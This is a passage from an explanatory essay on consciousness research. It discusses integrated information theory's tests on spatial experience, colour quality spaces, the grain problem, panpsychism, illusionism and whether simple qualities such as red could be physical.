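| Neurorepresentationalism | It removes some of the evidence that the brain combines to estimate distance | The distance looks normal or slightly too short |

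The researchers began collecting data in 2023. In November 2026 they reported that testing of patients was well advanced but unfinished, so there are no results yet. The only earlier attempt to measure the extent of space across such a scotoma tested two patients, who saw things that spanned the damaged region as compressed. If most of the new patients see normal distances, IIT's account of space will be seriously weakened. Its supporters could reply that people who have lived with a scotoma for years have learned to correct their judgements, but the theory's prediction concerns what patients experience, and the supporters agreed to the test in advance.

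A companion study uses the natural blind spot, the area without light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) expect IIT to imply that people experience less space there, because less visual cortex corresponds to it. Earlier experiments found little or no distortion across the blind spot, which is weak evidence against IIT. Damaged cortex provides the clearer test, because the cortex corresponding to the blind spot is healthy and receives signals from the other eye. In January 2026 the team was still collecting data.

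### Working backwards to colour

For colour, IIT researchers plan to start with the connections between neurons, because introspection reveals no structure within a hue for them to match. Tononi and Boly conjecture that the hue of a small patch depends on a cluster of densely connected neurons, which they call a clique, with one at every point of the neural grid that provides felt space. A researcher would map the connections within a clique and calculate its cause-effect structure, called the kernel. Different states of the same clique would give the kernels of different hues. The kernels would have to explain why hues are so unlike timbres, why red is closer to orange than to blue, why no two hues are interchangeable, and how hue is related to saturation and brightness.

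Tononi and Boly also use the clique to explain why people can attend to a place but not to a part of red. The brain can strengthen the signals from one region of a grid, but it may have no way to do the same for a few neurons within a clique. An experimenter might still do this by stimulating some of those neurons or altering their connections. This would be a good test if she had predicted how the colour should change.

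So far there is no kernel to test. Hendren and colleagues call the idea "just a placeholder for now", and Grasso and colleagues call their account of such qualities a proof of concept. Hendren and colleagues expect that even a complete kernel would be hard to interpret, because a researcher could line up two kernels by brightness or saturation instead of hue. They suggest using people's similarity ratings to find which feature of the kernels corresponds to hue. But if researchers choose a feature because it reproduces the ratings, the match is not evidence for the theory. To test the theory, they would have to choose the feature using one set of colours and then predict ratings of others, or predict from the wiring how a colour-blind person's ratings will differ.

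Brain recordings also raise doubts about where the cliques are. Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, report that researchers can tell which colour a person is seeing from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, or in V4, a later one, but only V4 activity matches how similar the colours look. Tononi and Boly put the cliques in early visual areas only for the sake of argument, so they could move them. They could also say that a kernel depends on connections as well as activity, so comparing the two areas' activity alone is not fair. That reply would protect the conjecture but make it harder to test with existing recordings.

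Grasso and colleagues defend extending IIT's account from space to colour as an inference from a good explanation. If an experience of space, time or an object is identical to a cause-effect structure, they think it reasonable to conclude that an experience of red is too. Scientists often extend a successful theory to cases they cannot inspect, as astronomers do when they apply physics tested on Earth to the inside of a star. But IIT researchers chose space and time because people can find parts in them, so they were not a fair sample of experience. A follower of Locke would expect the method to work for space and time and fail for red.

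Hendren and colleagues also hold other theories to a standard that IIT may not meet for colour. They object to theorists who match an experience with a brain process as a brute fact, without explaining why the two go together. IIT is supposed to do better because people can find the same structure in their experience that researchers find in the wiring. Nobody can find such a structure in red. However well a kernel predicted the similarities between colours, a person could not recognise its parts in what she sees, so the identity between red and its kernel would look like another brute fact. IIT researchers can answer that the theory's success with space and time already justifies the identity. Their case for colour then depends entirely on that success, so the scotoma results matter for red as well.

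Pain suits the theory better. Tononi and Boly suggest that a burn on a fingertip combines a kernel for the burning quality, a region of felt bodily space, a stretch of felt time, and concepts of badness and of wanting to withdraw. This fits Grahek's view that patients with asymbolia keep the sensation of pain but lose its unpleasantness. But Tononi and Boly do not examine the kernel for the burning quality, so the patients provide no evidence about its structure.

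### Where red comes to be like orange

Most other theories of consciousness do not require each quality to have an inner structure. Fleming and Shea compare three families of these theories. On local theories, the right activity in sensory areas is enough for a person to experience a colour. On global workspace theories, she experiences it when her brain shares the information with many systems, such as those for memory, speech and planning. On higher-order theories, her brain must monitor or represent its own sensory state.

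All three can allow that the way a colour feels depends partly on its relations to other colours, though they may disagree over which relations count. On a modest view, a person experiences relations only between colours she is actually experiencing. Fleming and Shea compare a single colour, on this view, to the mercury level in a thermometer, which shows one temperature but not the others. On a bolder view, the feel of red depends on the whole range of colours she could experience. They compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to every other place on the map. Hakwan Lau, who favours the bolder view, concludes that a creature that could experience only a single flash of light would not experience it as having any particular colour.

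On the bolder view, red has a kind of hidden structure but no parts. Someone looking at red cannot inspect the rest of her colour space, yet if she lost the ability to see blues, red would feel different to her. She might not notice the change, since she would have to compare the red she sees now with one she remembers.

To test this, an experimenter would have to disable the neurons that encode blues and then recreate exactly the activity that red used to produce, perhaps by using light to activate particular neurons. On the bolder view, the experience should differ even though the activity is the same, and on the modest view it should not. Experimenters can currently do this mostly in animals, which cannot describe colours. Fleming and Shea suggest finding out which stimuli the animals treat as similar. That would help, but it would be hard to tell from the animals' choices whether red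 itself felt different or only its relations to other colours had changed. Fleming and Shea see some support for the bolder view in the experiment by Song and colleagues, in which training at two places changed the apparent distance between other places.

If the bolder view is right, it causes trouble for some theories and not for others.

| Kind of theory | What makes a colour conscious | Whether the whole range of colours can affect how it feels |
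|---|---|---|
| Local | Activity in sensory areas | Easily, through the connections within those areas |
| Full-content workspace or higher-order | A further representation of the colour, often in the prefrontal cortex | With difficulty, because that representation would have to include the whole range |
| Lean workspace or higher-order | A process that shares the sensory activity or marks it as reliable, without copying it | Easily, because the sensory areas still hold the colour information |

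Recordings from monkeys and from patients show that the prefrontal cortex carries information about what they see. But its response is briefer than that of sensory areas, and it exaggerates or compresses features depending on the task. Sensory areas keep a stable arrangement of similarities for as long as a person looks. Scans by Ambati and colleagues showed much the same for colour, with frontal and parietal patterns that changed with the rating task. BiopharmaTrend's *No Clear Winner* reports on a seven-year study that tested IIT against workspace theory. The researchers found no information in prefrontal signals about the identity of the things participants saw, although the participants were conscious of it. They also did not find the sustained connectivity that IIT predicted. The evidence so far favours local or lean theories of felt similarity, though recordings may be too coarse to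 pick up information that is there.

The theories also disagree about whether an experience can have parts the person doesn't notice. Suppose the ear separates an overtone from the rest of a note, neurons in the auditory cortex respond to it, and the listener reports a single sound. On a local theory, she may well be experiencing the overtone without noticing it, as Helmholtz thought. On a full-content theory, if the overtone drops out before the further representation forms, she does not experience it at all, as James's view would suggest. The same recording of her brain could fit both theories. Fleming and Shea think experimenters might distinguish them by interfering with sensory and prefrontal activity at once, but the experimenters would still need some way of knowing what the listener experienced.

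Integrated information theory (IIT) researchers argue in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* that it is a mistake to let reports settle what people experience, since people can report what they see only because they see it. Experience does come before report, but it does not follow that people experience more than they could ever report.

### Smooth colours and a granular brain

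Some philosophers have thought that the smoothness of colours shows that experience cannot be a state of the brain. In the early 1960s Wilfrid Sellars discussed a pink ice cube that looks pink through and through, down to the smallest region a person can consider. The particles that make up the cube are not pink, and there are gaps between them. The same difficulty arises if the pinkness is in the perceiver instead, because her brain is also made of separate cells and particles. Philosophers call this the grain problem. Sellars expected a finished science to include sensory items among the basic constituents of the world, and he did not conclude that people have immaterial minds.

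In 1993, Michael Lockwood identified several mismatches between experience and the physical world. A patch of colour seems uniform, while the brain activity behind it is scattered and varied. The structure people find in experience, such as the layout of a scene, does not resemble the structure of brain tissue. And people experience an enormous range of qualities, although physicists recognise only a few kinds of basic property.

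According to the argument from uniformity, the red we experience has no divisions and every brain state does, so the red is not a brain state. The argument depends on what introspection shows. Someone who finds no divisions may have missed some, so defenders of the argument have to claim that people positively see the smoothness of red. Comparing red to a newspaper photograph, which looks smooth from across a room although it consists of dots, does not answer them. The comparison explains how a look can differ from the ink that causes it, but Sellars was asking about the look itself.

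A better reply is that a brain state can represent a surface as uniform without being uniform, just as someone can write the word "smooth" on rough paper. On this view, neither the ice cube nor the brain has to be uniformly pink. This will satisfy philosophers such as Byrne and Hilbert, who think of colours as properties that objects appear to have, but not those who think the experience itself has the quality, because the account then seems to leave out the pink.

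According to IIT, experience depends on units of one particular size and duration, which Tononi and Boly suppose, for illustration, to be small columns of neurons over about 30 milliseconds. A change too small or too brief to switch a unit's state should make no difference to experience, so we would not feel gaps between molecules. We would not feel gaps between the units either, because neighbouring units also form larger groups that bridge them. This explains why a red patch could feel continuous across space, but not why the red at any one point seems to have no parts. For that, the theory depends on the claim that attention cannot reach inside a clique.

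Barrett and colleagues point out that the calculations of integrated information theory (IIT) apply only to discrete units that change in discrete steps, whereas the best current theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields. They think IIT will have to be reformulated to fit these theories.

### Experiences built from smaller experiences

Hendren and colleagues recall an old complaint that physicists can tell us how an electron behaves but not what its mass or charge is in itself. Some philosophers, following Bertrand Russell, suggest that this unknown inner nature is conscious, or nearly so. Panpsychists who take this view often add that a person's experience is made up of the experiences of the particles in her brain. This makes it less puzzling that matter can be conscious, but it raises what William Seager called the combination problem. As with James's twelve men and their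 sentence, it is hard to see why the feelings of many particles should add up to the feeling of one person. It is also unclear how a few basic qualities could produce colours, pains and the taste of mint.

Panpsychists of this kind need hidden parts more than anyone else does, but the experiments with mixtures give them only limited support. The octave in a guitar note and the unpleasantness of a pain are evidence that an experience can contain something that the person having it has not singled out. But a listener can hear the octave on its own and then recognise it in the note. Nobody has experienced the panpsychist's ingredients on their own, and they may be nothing like red. Wetness is a closer comparison because it seems unlike the cold and pressure that produce it, though these may be only its causes rather than parts of it. Roelofs's idea that people confuse experiences they cannot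 attend to separately explains why someone would overlook the ingredients, but only if she has all of them together, which James denied was possible.

Barrett and colleagues describe IIT as implying a distinctive kind of panpsychism, in which small conscious or nearly conscious systems fill all of space. But in IIT, large experiences are not made of small ones. When two systems overlap, only the more strongly integrated one can be conscious. The neurons that support a person's experience of red therefore have no experiences of their own, and the parts of that experience would be causal distinctions rather than tiny feelings. This avoids the combination problem but has an odd consequence. Tononi and Boly expect that if someone gradually weakened the connections between the two halves of a brain, a minor change would at some point suddenly split one consciousness into two.

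### Simplicity as a product of introspection

In 2016 the philosopher Keith Frankish distinguished weak from strong illusionism. According to weak illusionism, experiences have felt qualities, but introspection wrongly presents those qualities as simple, private or beyond description. According to strong illusionism, experiences have no felt qualities, and introspection misrepresents them as having some.

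Weak illusionism fits the evidence well. Human introspection could make a complicated experience of red seem simple, much as the lights on Aydede and Güzeldere's imaginary device would make shapes seem simple. Lee and the IIT researchers are weak illusionists about this feature, since they think it possible or certain that the experience of red has structure although it seems to have none. People who report finding no parts in the experience are not necessarily under an illusion, because the mistake is to conclude that it has none.

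Explaining why red seems simple does not show that the experience of red has no felt quality, as strong illusionism claims. A person can be wrong about the number of speckles on a hen and still be seeing speckles. Frankish and others argue that introspection gives the brain a rough summary of its own states, and that a brain with such a summary would describe its states as having simple and indescribable qualities even if they had none. Critics object that if red seems to have a felt quality, then there is already an experience with that quality. Frankish replies that for a quality to seem present is for the brain to represent it as present, which it could do falsely. The limits of introspection make it likely that people misjudge some features of their experience, but they do not settle whether there is any felt quality to misjudge.

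An illusionist also has to explain why introspection makes some experiences seem simple but not others. People can pick out the notes in a chord and the regions of a page, for example. The best explanations of this difference appeal to lost information and the limits of attention. People who believe in felt qualities can accept these explanations too, so the evidence from training is no reason to prefer strong illusionism.

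### Whether simple qualities could be physical

Even if Locke was right that red has no parts, red could still be physical. Physicists treat the charge of an electron as having no parts, and charge is physical. But charge belongs to basic particles, while experiences of red seem to belong only to creatures with complicated nervous systems. A physicalist therefore has to choose between saying that red is complicated and only seems simple, and following Sellars in adding sensory qualities to the basic constituents of the physical world.

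A more serious argument concerns explanation. *Qualia and Introspection* (Beaton, 2009) describes how chemists explain water. Someone who knows how the molecules behave and what people mean by water could not reasonably deny that there is water. The explanation works because chemists can derive water's many features, such as freezing, boiling and being transparent, from the molecules. If red has no features except the way it feels, there seems to be nothing to derive, and whatever scientists learn about the brain, it will be possible to imagine the same brain with a different colour experience.

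A scientist could derive some features of colours, because each colour has its own pattern of similarities to the others, and the pattern is uneven enough to count against a simple rotation of the colour circle. The argument therefore needs the bolder assumption that two people could differ in how red feels while doing, saying and noticing exactly the same things. Some physicalists have accepted this assumption. Beaton quotes the Churchlands, who suggested that the searing quality of a pain might be a firing rate of 60 hertz in some nerve pathway. He answers that if two people say and do all the same things, their minds do not differ in any way that the firing rate could explain. He agrees with David Chalmers that anyone who makes the bolder assumption should give up physicalism, but he argues that the assumption is a theory of how introspection works. Philosophers disagree deeply about introspection,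 so they are not entitled to build such a theory into the definition of a felt quality.

Beaton's criticism applies especially to the claim that sensory qualities are simple. People believe that red has no parts because they have looked for parts by introspection and found none. An argument against physicalism that starts from the simplicity of red is no more reliable than that introspection.

If scientists discovered a structure in red, critics of physicalism could still object. Felt space already has parts that anyone can find, and IIT researchers have matched them in detail with a grid, yet one can still ask why a grid with that structure should feel like anything. Tononi and Boly find it strange that philosophers ask such questions about colour and pain but hardly ever about space. They suggest that we take space for granted because we are always in it, like fish in water. Space may also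 seem less mysterious because it has parts that people can begin to match with something in the brain. If so, red seems harder to explain than space because it seems simple, but the question of why it feels like anything remains for both.
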